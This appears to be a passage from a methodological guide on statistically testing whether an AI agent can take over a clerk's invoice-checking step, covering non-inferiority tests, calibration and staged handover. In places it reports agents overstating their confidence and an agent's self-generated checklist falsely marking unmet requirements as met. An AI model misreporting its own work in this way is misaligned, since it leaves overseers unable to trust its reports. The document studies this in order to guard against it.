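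Evidence from other kinds of work suggests that models share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of highly accurate AI judges had an average correlation of 0.56, and the judges made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent ones would, even when they came from different developers. A common formula for the number of independent opinions that *n* equally correlated ones are worth is

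*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

with ρ as the correlation. For three verdicts and a correlation of 0.56, this gives about 1.4. Repeated runs of one model could be more alike still. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) asked models the same law-school admission questions five times. A model that got a question wrong typically chose the same wrong answer every time, and voting recovered only 18 of 1,037 questions for GPT-5.

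*Rating Roulette* (2025) found that AI judges were more accurate using the majority verdict from three runs than in a single run on average. Chance affects interface work more than multiple-choice questions, because a misplaced click or a slow page can make a run fail. Voting probably helps with such accidents, but not with a kind of fault the agent doesn't recognise.

The company can find out which situation it is in by filling in the table's first four rows with results from its own 200 planted faults. If most misses are shared across runs, a different model may be a better second reviewer than another run of the same model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that mixing leading commercial models with openly available ones gave the most independent errors and the most accurate majority vote of the combinations it tested.

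### A test protocol

The tester runs all 1,620 cases three times under normal conditions, for a total of 4,860 runs, and restores the programs before each run. He can add runs, say up to ten, for especially expensive faults or those on which the verdicts differ. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also suggests more runs when results vary or mistakes matter more. It recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, which prevents the team from lowering them after a disappointing test.

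Then he changes one condition at a time, using a smaller set of 100 planted faults, 20 of each type, and the 100 original invoices. He runs each case three times, so each changed condition takes 600 runs.

| Condition | What to change | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | One smaller and one larger screen than the agent will use | The records and window contents |
| Layout | Column order, theme and saved views from another user's account | All fields needed for the check |
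| Pop-ups and interruptions | A session warning over the buttons, a minimised window, a brief network error | A way to close or recover from each |
| Slow loading | The delivery record appears after 2, 10 or 30 seconds | The time limit the agent will have in daily use |
| Wording | Two new versions of the instruction, written by different people | The rules for passing, stopping and referring |

The interruptions resemble those in *AgentHijack* (2026), a test of everyday desktop disturbances. Saved views deserve attention because robustness tests have focused on artificial or temporary changes and neglected lasting differences between users' screens, as *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out. For example, a clerk may have hidden the surcharge column years ago because she knows where else to find the surcharge.

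Before the agent starts, a person should complete a few cases under each condition to confirm that the right verdict is still reachable. The tester can then use McNemar's test to compare which faults the agent catches in all three runs with and without the change. Testing five conditions at the 5% level gives up to a 23% chance of at least one false warning even if none of them has an effect (assuming the tests are independent), so the tester should repeat a borderline result with new cases.

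#### Reporting the spread

Three runs on the same 200 faults are not 600 independent tests. If the tester treats them as independent, he gets a 95% confidence interval of about 77–83% around the detection rate of 80%. With the partly shared errors above, the correct interval is about 75–85%, hardly narrower than the 74–86% from a single run. He calculates it from how much the share of successful runs varies from fault to fault. More runs show how consistent the agent is on these faults, but the tester needs more faults to learn how well it will do on others.

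The report gives the average detection and false alarm rates with these intervals, the lowest and highest result among the three complete passes, and the number of faults caught in three, two, one or no runs. It lists each changed condition separately. If the company plans to combine several runs, the tester calculates the error rates from the combined verdicts he observed, because formulas that assume independent runs may greatly overstate the benefit of combining them.

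## Deciding whether the agent is good enough

Once the clerk and the agent have reviewed the same invoices, the company has to decide whether the agent can take over. It can check whether the agent agrees with its clerks as closely as they agree with each other, or whether the agent catches known faults as often as they do.

An agent can agree with human reviewers and still miss faults. If three clerks all overlook surcharges on the last line, an agent that catches them will score lower on agreement than one that also overlooks them. Agreement is the natural measure when human opinion defines the right answer, as in judging whether a remark is ironic. Whether an invoice is correct doesn't depend on what the clerks think, so detecting faults matters more for this step. But many companies have plenty of old verdicts and no list of known faults, so they will be tempted to rely on agreement.

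### Agreement with human reviewers

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test for replacing human annotators with a language model. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. With three clerks, A, B and C, it works like this:

1. Leave out clerk A. For each invoice, count how many of the other two gave the same verdict as the agent, and how many gave the same verdict as A.
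2. Calculate ρ_agent, the share of invoices on which the agent matches B and C at least as well as A does, and ρ_A, the share on which A matches them at least as well as the agent does. Ties count towards both.
3. Test the null hypothesis ρ_agent ≤ ρ_A − ε against the alternative ρ_agent > ρ_A − ε, using a paired *t*-test. The margin ε is an allowance for the higher cost of human work.
4. Do the same for B and C, and correct the results for the extra chances of a lucky win that come with several tests.
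5. The agent passes if it wins against at least half of the clerks.

When faults are rare, an agent can pass the basic version of this test without catching any. Suppose the clerks review 100 invoices, two of them faulty. All three clerks stop both faulty invoices, and each also stops a different sound invoice by mistake. An agent that approves everything does worse than clerk A on the two faulty invoices, better on the one A wrongly stopped, and equally well on the other 97. That gives ρ_agent = 0.98 and ρ_A = 0.99. With ε = 0.1, the agent wins comfortably against all three clerks and passes. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which a company with rare faults would need.

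The test also normally requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes all three inventors of the older test, removes this requirement. It compares agreement within an all-human panel with agreement after the model replaces one person. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but can handle more than two raters.

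Each round of the test draws a new sample of items from the data, with repetition allowed, and three human labels for each item. It then replaces one of the three labels at random with the model's. With *R*ₕ as the agreement of the human panel and *R*ₘ as that of the mixed panel, the hypotheses are

H₀: *R*ₘ + ε ≤ *R*ₕ  and  H₁: *R*ₘ + ε > *R*ₕ,

where ε = 0.1 × (1 − *R*ₕ) for a panel of three. The model may therefore increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If the human panel's agreement is 0.60, the mixed panel's may fall to 0.56. The study repeated the draw 300 times, and a model passed if *R*ₘ − *R*ₕ + ε was above zero at the 5th percentile of the results.

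AltRA-Test would reject the agent that approves everything. In the example with 100 invoices, the clerks' agreement is about 0.66, so the margin is 0.03. Putting this agent on the panel lowers agreement to about 0.32, a drop much larger than the margin.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which asks the model to reason step by step, models passed in 71 of 201 model–dataset pairs. When each model could use its best prompt for the dataset, they passed in 95. Some of the additional passes may be luck, since each model had up to five attempts. Similarly, a company that tries five versions of an agent and keeps the one that passes may be keeping one that passed by luck.

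Whether a model passed depended mostly on the task. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set about loneliness, where the human panel's agreement was 0.90 and the best model lowered it to 0.61.

About 100 items were often enough for the test. Models that passed with 300 items needed an average of 115 to pass. In simulations with known right answers, the test accepted 88% of the models that were better than people when it used 100 items, and 98% when it used 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the models that were worse than people. Tasks with only two possible labels need more items, so a company whose reviewers only pass or stop invoices should plan for more than 100.

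One real dataset of small photographs has reliable labels, so the test's results could be checked against them. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. However, people were 94% accurate on these images, so agreeing with them usually meant being right.

Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors the model shares with the clerks. Adding items, or clerks who make the same errors, won't fix this. A pass is also meaningless when human agreement is very low. A model answering at random began to pass when agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is 0.2 or higher.

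### Catching known faults as often as the clerk

An ordinary statistical test isn't suitable for showing that the agent detects faulty invoices as well as the clerk does. It checks for a difference between their detection rates, and with a small sample it will often miss one that exists. If the clerk stops 17 of 20 faulty invoices and the agent stops 14, the difference isn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that they are equally good.

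A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the replacement. The company first fixes a margin δ, the largest loss in detection it will accept. With *p*_A as the agent's detection rate and *p*_C as the clerk's, the hypotheses are

H₀: *p*_A ≤ *p*_C − δ  and  H₁: *p*_A > *p*_C − δ.

The agent passes only if the data rule out a loss of δ or more. Under this rule, a small sample makes it harder for the agent to pass.

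If the two reviewers see different faulty cases, each needs about

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_C(1 − *p*_C)] / δ²

cases. The value *z*₁ = 1.645 limits the chance of accepting an agent exactly δ worse to 5%. The value *z*₂ = 0.842 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of accepting an agent that is as good as the clerk. With a detection rate of 90% on both sides and a margin of 5 percentage points,

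*n* = 2.487² × 0.18 / 0.0025 ≈ 445.

At the clerk's actual rate of 85%, the number rises to about 630, because rates closer to 50% vary more from sample to sample.

#### Using the same cases for both

Reviewing the same cases usually reduces the number needed. If the clerk and the agent both miss a badly smudged invoice, it doesn't affect the difference between them, and neither does an obvious fault that both catch. Only split verdicts matter, where one stops the faulty invoice and the other doesn't. For two equally good reviewers, the number of cases is

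*n* = 2.487² × *s* / δ²,

where *s* is the share of split verdicts. If each misses 10% of the faults and half of those misses are on the same invoices, *s* is 10% and the test needs about 247 faulty invoices, all of which both reviewers see. If their misses are unrelated, *s* is 18% and the formula gives 445 again, though one set of 445 now serves both reviewers. Pairing lowers the number below that only if the reviewers tend to find the same faults hard.

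Suppose the company's 200 planted faults produce these results:

| | Agent stops | Agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Clerk stops** | 160 | 10 |
| **Clerk passes** | 12 | 18 |

The clerk stopped 170 and the agent 172, so the agent is one percentage point ahead. With *b* = 12 faults that only the agent stopped and *c* = 10 that only the clerk stopped, the standard error of this difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √21.98 / 200 ≈ 2.3 points.

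The lower 95% limit is 1 − 1.645 × 2.34, or about −2.9 points. The agent passes if the allowed margin is 5 points but would fail if it were 2.5, even though it caught more faults than the clerk.

The agent's verdicts in this test must come from the same procedure the company will use every day, whether that is a single run or a majority vote.

### Showing that the agent misses almost nothing

For some steps, matching the current reviewer isn't enough. A company may want evidence that the agent misses fewer than 5% of faults, however many the reviewer misses. If the agent's true miss rate were 5%, its chance of catching *n* faults in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. This chance first falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so a test with 59 faults provides that evidence, at 95% confidence, only if the agent catches all of them.

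If 2% of invoices are faulty, a random sample of 2,950 will contain 59 faulty ones on average, but fewer than 59 about half the time. To be 95% sure of getting at least 59, the company needs to sample about 3,600. Somebody also has to find every faulty invoice in the sample without relying on the agent, or the agent's misses will stay hidden. Planting faults avoids most of this work, but planted faults may be easier for an agent to catch than real ones.

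The test can also often fail good agents. An agent that misses only 1% of faults has a 55% chance of getting through 59 faulty cases without a miss. Allowing one miss raises its chance of passing to 76% but requires 93 faulty cases. The company has to choose between the two plans in advance, because adding cases after the first miss can push the chance of wrongly accepting an agent above 5%.

The clerk misses 15%, so she would almost certainly fail either version. A company that holds the agent to this standard is asking for a much better reviewer than the one it has, and rejecting the agent leaves the clerk's miss rate unchanged.

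### Setting the margin from the cost of a false pass

A margin of 5 points is common in examples, but nothing about invoices makes it the right one. The company's own costs give a better figure. If *S* is the monthly saving from replacing the clerk, *F* the number of faulty invoices a month and *C* the cost of a false pass, the loss in detection that would use up the whole saving is

δ_max = *S* / (*F* × *C*).

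Suppose the clerk's work on this step costs €4,500 a month. The agent costs €2,100, including the time people spend on its referrals, which leaves a saving of €2,400. With 200 faulty invoices a month and €480 per false pass,

δ_max = 2,400 / (200 × 480) = 2.5 points.

With a margin of 5 points, the company could accept an agent that loses it €2,400 a month. The company would break even at 2.5 points, so if it wanted to keep at least half of the saving, it would choose a margin of 1.25 points. If each false pass cost €4,800, the break-even margin would be 0.25 points, and no affordable test could show that an agent only as good as the clerk is within that margin.

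The test therefore hasn't shown that the agent with 172 detections is good enough. It may well be as good as the clerk, but the data are also compatible with a loss of 2.9 points, which would cost about €2,750 a month.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of faulty invoices needed. If the two reviewers are equally good and split on 11% of the faults, as in the table, a 5-point margin needs about 270 faulty invoices and a 2.5-point margin about 1,090. At 50 planted faults a month, measuring the clerk on 1,090 would take almost two years. But if the agent's true detection rate is 90% and the clerk's is 85%, about 120 are enough for the 2.5-point margin, because the true difference is much further from the margin. A company with 200 faults and a tight margin can therefore usually approve only an agent that is better than its clerk. Approving an equally good one without testing more faults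 would mean taking a financial risk the company hadn't measured.

False alarms need a limit too. There are 49 times as many sound invoices as faulty ones, so one extra percentage point of false alarms costs €1,960 a month, about twice as much as a one-point drop in the detection rate. Even if the clerk and the agent each stop 10 of 1,000 ordinary invoices, the agent's actual false alarm rate could be about 0.7 points higher than the clerk's, which would use up more than half of the saving.

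Better detection can offset some additional false alarms, but separate margins don't allow for this. The tester can instead compare the two reviewers' total monthly losses. He samples the test cases with replacement, as in AltRA-Test. He draws faulty and sound invoices separately, weights them to match a normal month, and calculates the difference in loss for each sample. The agent passes if its additional loss is below the saving in at least 95% of the samples.

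Some companies can't choose their margin freely. Read strictly, the "No decrease" clause in the draft Annex 22 leaves medicine manufacturers no margin, so an agent replacing an inspector would have to be measurably better than the inspector to pass such a test.

Small losses can also add up over repeated replacements. If the company tests each new version of the agent only against the previous one, with a margin of 2.5 points, four updates could lower detection by up to 10 points. Comparing every version with the original human baseline prevents this.

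### When one category outweighs the average

An agent that catches half of the double billing and all of the other planted faults has an average catch rate of 90%. That is better than the clerk's 85%, so the agent would probably pass the non-inferiority test. The company can still reasonably reject it, because the average is a reliable guide only if future faults resemble those in the test set, and suppliers may learn to exploit the agent's weakness on double billing.

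Omar and colleagues found a case like this in a dataset of opinions about the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed AltRA-Test when the human labels came from everyone. The researchers then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, passed in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in the Latinx group.

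Requiring a pass in every category means that good agents are sometimes rejected by chance. If each of five tests has 80% power and the results are independent, an agent as good as the clerk passes all five only 33% of the time. With 40 faults of each type, each test would have less than 80% power.

With so few cases, a minimum score for each type of fault works better. The company might reject any agent that stops fewer than 28 of the 40 faults of any one type. An agent with a true detection rate of 85% on every type would be rejected only about 2% of the time. An agent that detects half of the double billing would be rejected about 99% of the time. The minimum wouldn't reliably catch smaller weaknesses, since an agent that detects 70% of one type would pass more than half the time. The company should therefore set a higher minimum for faults that are especially expensive, and plant more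 of them.

### A trial that counted missed cancers

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior to standard screening on interval cancer, the outcome that screening is meant to prevent. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

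The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Counting them is close to counting false passes directly, although some are new cancers that no reviewer could have seen. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set the margin at 20%, or a ratio of 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed narrowly, with the top of the interval just below the margin.

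Interval cancers are rare, so even an increase equal to the trial's 20% margin would have meant about one additional case for every 2,800 women. Whether less work for radiologists justifies that risk is a value judgment. The trial shows only that the actual increase is unlikely to be larger.

Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. However, the confidence interval extends to an 18% increase, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that the reduction wasn't statistically significant. The trial provides good evidence that AI support didn't make screening much worse by this measure, but only weak evidence that it reduced interval cancers. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in one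 group and 93 in the other, a total of fewer than 180 among 106,000 participants.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a significant difference. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. According to the position paper, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of these and interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, reproduces the published sensitivities almost exactly. About two thirds of the improvement comes from the larger number found at screening, and the rest from fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have harmed the woman, but the panel thinks this is unlikely to explain the result, since most of them were small, invasive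 and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the trial's interim result for the first 80,033 participants: 6.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. This suggested that detection hadn't fallen, but continuing the trial mattered because only later diagnoses could show how many cancers the screening had missed.

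Random assignment in the MASAI trial makes it unlikely that differences between the women explain the results, and the radiologists were doing their normal work. However, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if the AI gave the verdict alone. The AI both chose which images got a second reading and helped radiologists see cancers, and the trial can't separate these two effects.

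The invoice company could copy the design by randomly sending half of its invoices to the clerk and half to the agent. With a 5-point margin, and if the clerk and the agent each detect 85% of faulty invoices, it would need about 1,260 faulty invoices in total, which would take more than six months of normal work to collect. It would also need to audit both halves thoroughly, because false passes, unlike most missed cancers, may never come to light by themselves.

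### A comparison that counted preferences

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared AI and human reviews of scholarly articles. They used 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to comment on drafts before their colleagues submit them to journals. A version of Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote a matching review for each human review. According to Inside Higher Ed, GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors compared ten randomly selected pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. Wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result, because King had expected to find support for human reviewing and the result threatens a service that his institute invented.

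The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and its human evaluation is small. If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% corresponds to 26 of 30 judgements, but they cover only ten pairs. Even ten wins out of ten would be compatible with a true preference rate of about 74%. The much larger comparison depends entirely on one AI model judging another model's writing.

Its measure of quality is the more serious limitation. The political scientist Musgrave points out in *The Machine Starts* that the judges didn't see the papers under review. They could tell which review was clearer, more thorough or closer to the scoring criteria, but couldn't check whether the criticisms were true. A review that invented a serious flaw in the statistics might have impressed them more than one that correctly found the statistics sound.

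Musgrave also objects that the study had no placebo test to separate the effect of style from that of content, although the paper mentions that AI models tend to favour AI-written text. For such a test, a model could rewrite the human reviews in its own style without adding any points. If judges preferred the rewritten versions, style would explain at least part of the result. Musgrave also had Claude Opus 5.5 review the paper, and it raised many of the same concerns.

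The comparison provides some evidence that experienced editors like reading AI reviews, which matters if the purpose is to give an author useful comments. It doesn't show that AI reviewers find more errors in a paper, or that editors would make better decisions with their help. For the invoice step, the equivalent would be asking the finance director which of two explanations for stopping an invoice she prefers, without showing her the invoice.

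GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes another study of AI reviewers, led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California, which measured how many errors they detected. The experiment reused three medical papers with planted errors from a 2008 study, in which 607 human reviewers had found 27% of the errors. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% and GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%. In a further test on 58 clinical trials published in 2026, the best result was 99%, which makes it less likely that the models did well only because they had seen the 2008 material in training.

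This is much better evidence about the ability to find errors than a preference vote, but the human baseline is probably too low. Nobody told the 2008 reviewers to list every error, so some may have stopped once they found a good reason to reject the paper, while the models kept looking. The invoice company would create the same bias if it counted every fault the agent listed on an invoice but let the clerk stop reading after the first. It avoids this by planting one fault per invoice and scoring the verdict.

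## Handing the step over and checking it afterwards

An acceptance test measures how an agent performs on copies of the three programs. In daily use, the agent also handles invoices that nobody selected, and the people around it work differently because it is there. The company can therefore hand over the step in four stages and decide beforehand which results will move it to the next stage or back to an earlier one. The limits below are for an agent that stops 80% of faulty invoices and 0.5% of sound ones.

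| Stage | Whose verdict counts | Move on when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs alongside the clerk | The clerk's | Its results on 200 planted faults match those of the acceptance test | It changes a record, or often ends without a verdict |
| The agent advises | The clerk's, after she has seen the agent's | The two together miss fewer faults than the clerk alone | She catches less than a quarter of the faults the agent misses |
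| The agent passes easy cases | The agent's for those, the clerk's for the rest | The referral rule holds on new cases, and the clerk rarely overturns the agent's stops | More than 6 of 50 planted faults slip through in a month |
| The agent decides, and people re-check a sample | The agent's, except for referrals | (last stage) | More than 6 of 50 planted faults slip through, or the agent stops fewer than 34 |

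In the first stage, the agent reviews live invoices through a read-only account and records its verdicts in a log the clerk can't see. It has to review each invoice before she does, so it can't see her verdict either. At 50 planted faults a month, this stage takes four months.

### When the agent only advises

Once the clerk sees the agent's verdict, she may accept it instead of checking the invoice herself. This tendency, called automation bias, is easy to understand here because almost every careful check would confirm the agent's advice. Of the 9,791 invoices it recommends passing each month, only 40 are faulty, or one in 245. The low-prevalence effect probably gets worse too, since she used to find a fault in one invoice out of 50.

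Suppose she stops every faulty invoice that the agent flags. If she also catches 85% of the 40 faults it misses, the two of them let through 6 a month, compared with 30 when she works alone. If she catches only a quarter of the 40, they let through 30, so the agent's advice hasn't helped, and if she catches fewer, the company would be safer without the agent. The tester can plant faults to measure what share of the agent's misses she catches, but the agent will miss only about ten planted faults a month, so he needs several months of results.

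Experiments with people who check agents' work don't suggest that she will catch 85%. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an interface agent that displays its plan, actions and screenshots.

In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them got to the right answer.

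The second study compared three formats for summarising finished runs. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this in 39% of cases with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the formats, so this comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

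For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and compared this view with the ordinary one. Twelve new people each judged eight finished runs, half of them wrong. Their accuracy was 77.1% with the new view and 72.9% without it, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either view, so the whole gain came from two fewer false alarms. People found errors faster with the new view (230 seconds against 271), but their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The checklist may have contributed, because the researchers based it on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green check mark.

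In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had better results with a graph of the agent's steps. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed office tasks completed by an agent, such as screening CVs or sorting news articles, in 46 sessions. They judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it. Every run contained an error, so someone who rejected every run would have had a perfect score, and the study can't show whether the graph causes false alarms.

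The type of error may explain why a diagram of the process helped here and did badly in the other study. The graph helped most with the news task, where correct judgements rose from one in six to five in six. Each group of articles had gone to the wrong destination, which is visible in the graph. In the CV task, correct judgements rose only from two in six to three in six. The agent had accepted a fictional place as a European location, which the graph doesn't show. A list of the invoice agent's steps would show that it never opened the delivery record, but not that it read 80 as 100.

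People who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared several sources, such as the instruction and the output, were right in 17 of 23. They chose their own methods, so differences between the people may explain part of the gap. Still, a clerk who reads only the agent's reason is doing something close to looking only at the output.

The company also can't find out how well she checks by asking her. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write Python programs with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. People fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that passed the automatic checks. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

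An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. People also did better in the second half of the experiment (51% against 28%), after they had seen their earlier results. Practice may explain some of this, but showing the clerk which planted faults she missed takes little effort and is worth trying.

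The clerk could also record her own verdict before she sees the agent's. This gives the company one independent opinion, though she may change it afterwards, as some annotators did after reading the Universal Verifier's reasons. It seems best to keep the advisory stage short, partly because its results reflect the clerk and the agent together and so are weak evidence about an agent working alone.

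### Letting the agent pass the easy cases

In the third stage, the agent passes invoices it is sure about, and the clerk gets the rest. The company should define easy cases by the agent's measured errors, because the agent and the clerk may find different invoices difficult. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents on several operating systems, notes that people cope well with pop-ups and small layout changes but are slow at repetitive data entry. Agents can be efficient on simple screens but have trouble with dense ones and with tasks that require a long memory. A sixty-line invoice from a familiar supplier may therefore be routine for the clerk but difficult for the agent.

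The usual method is to have the agent state its confidence in each verdict and refer the invoice if the number is too low. This works only if the company knows what the number means. A stated confidence is calibrated if 98% of the verdicts given with "98% sure" are right. With the company's costs, referring an invoice is cheaper than passing it when the probability of a fault is above 2.5%. Suppose the tester sorts the agent's passes by stated confidence and weights the results to match a normal month:

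| Stated confidence in the pass | Invoices | Faulty | Actual share of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 9,391 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 98% | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Below 98% | 100 | 15 | 15% |

The actual share of faults in the middle group is 5%, so the company should refer that group. The agent's stated confidence of 98% implies a share of only 2%, at which the company would pass it. Referring only the last group lowers the monthly loss from €20,180 to €14,180, and referring both groups lowers it to €10,580. Relying on the agent's stated confidence would therefore cost €3,600 a month more than referring both.

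These figures assume that the person handling referrals never makes a mistake. If she stops 85% of the faulty invoices she receives from the agent's doubtful passes, the loss is about €12,700, still below the €16,360 that the baseline clerk's errors cost. The agent detects fewer faults than she does and would probably fail as a full replacement, but it may be good enough to take over the easy cases.

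This arrangement also gives the clerk a better job than she would have if the agent only advised her. Each month she receives 400 referrals and 209 invoices that the agent wants to stop, and 190 of these 609 are faulty. Because nearly a third of her cases are faulty, she is less likely to expect a match, although she may also stop more sound invoices.

#### Choosing the threshold and testing it

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a procedure for choosing such a threshold. They work for Scale AI and two universities, and tested 16 agents on 750 questions about hospital records. The agents used search tools rather than a screen. With a confidence threshold τ, the share of cases that end correctly is

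*R*(τ) = *c*(τ) × *a*(τ) + (1 − *c*(τ)) × *a*ₕ,

where *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* the share of those that are right, and *a*ₕ the share that is right after a person has reviewed them. The team chose each threshold on 375 cases, aiming five percentage points above the target to allow for luck. They then froze it and tested it on the other 375. An agent qualified only if the lower confidence limit of *R* was above the target. If it failed, nobody could adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases.

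GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Claude Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. An agent that is less confident when it is wrong needs less human review than an equally accurate one whose confidence is unrelated to its mistakes. Agents also differed in how many confidence values they used. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

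Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review is right 90% of the time and didn't measure it, so the whole system could never exceed 90%, however good the agent. They suggest reporting the lowest human success rate at which the agent still qualifies, which the invoice company can compare with the clerk's measured results. The company should also calculate the rule separately for passes, because *R* weights false passes and false alarms equally.

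#### How well agents know when they are wrong

Agents mostly overestimate their chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted success in 77% of tasks but succeeded in 22%. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances on command-line tasks before starting. On one test, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so by 38. On a harder test, every model lowered its estimate, but by less than its success rate fell. A confidence threshold set on ordinary invoices may therefore be too lenient for harder ones.

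Evidence from screens is more specific but concerns single clicks. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) asked models to click on a named element and state their confidence. For each of four sets of screenshots, the table shows the probability that a randomly chosen wrong click got a lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.50.

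| Model | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

Asking the same model the same question gave nearly perfect results on one set and mediocre results on another. Kumar and colleagues also tried other signals, such as whether repeated attempts agree. How the signals ranked on one commercial model barely predicted how they ranked on another (the average rank correlation was 0.13). The invoice company therefore has to calibrate a threshold on its own invoices, with the model it will use, rather than take one from a published study.

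Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration when they told the agent to look for bugs instead of asking how likely it was to have succeeded. An invoice agent could likewise look for a reason not to pay before it states its confidence. Companies that can modify their model could also train it to state its uncertainty with each click, as HyperClick does in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025). This training reduced confident errors.

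Some invoices need a referral however confident the agent is, for example because the delivery record is missing. Agents may not recognise these cases. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on instructions that should have made them stop. Some instructions contradicted themselves, such as clicking "delete" to save a file, and others contradicted the screen, such as clicking a red button when all the buttons were blue. The models averaged over 70% on ordinary instructions but stopped in under 10% of the contradictory cases.

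GPT-5 stopped in 4.4% of the self-contradictory cases and 1.1% of those that contradicted the screen. Telling it to check first whether the task was possible raised these figures to 50.6% and 48.4%, without lowering its score on ordinary tasks. The same instruction hardly helped UI-Venus-1.5-8B, a small model specialised in interfaces. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may stop more often, but stopping in half of the cases would still not be enough. The company can avoid relying on the agent here by using an ordinary program to check whether all three records appeared on the screen and refer the invoice if one didn't.

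An agent may also appear cautious because it gives up easily. In *WindowsWorld*, GPT-5.2 recognised only 25% of the impossible tasks. UiPath's agent scored high on them because it often judged tasks incomplete, but it did poorly on the possible tasks. A good result on undecidable invoices therefore counts only if the agent doesn't also refer many sound ones.

### Noticing when the agent gets worse

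In the last stage, the agent's decisions to stop invoices also take effect, and people re-check some of the invoices it passed. A simple plan is to draw 200 of these at random each month. If we ignore the referral rule, an agent that detects 80% of the faults passes 9,791 invoices, of which 40 are faulty, so the sample contains 0.8 faulty invoices on average. If the agent's detection rate falls to 50%, the average rises to 2.0.

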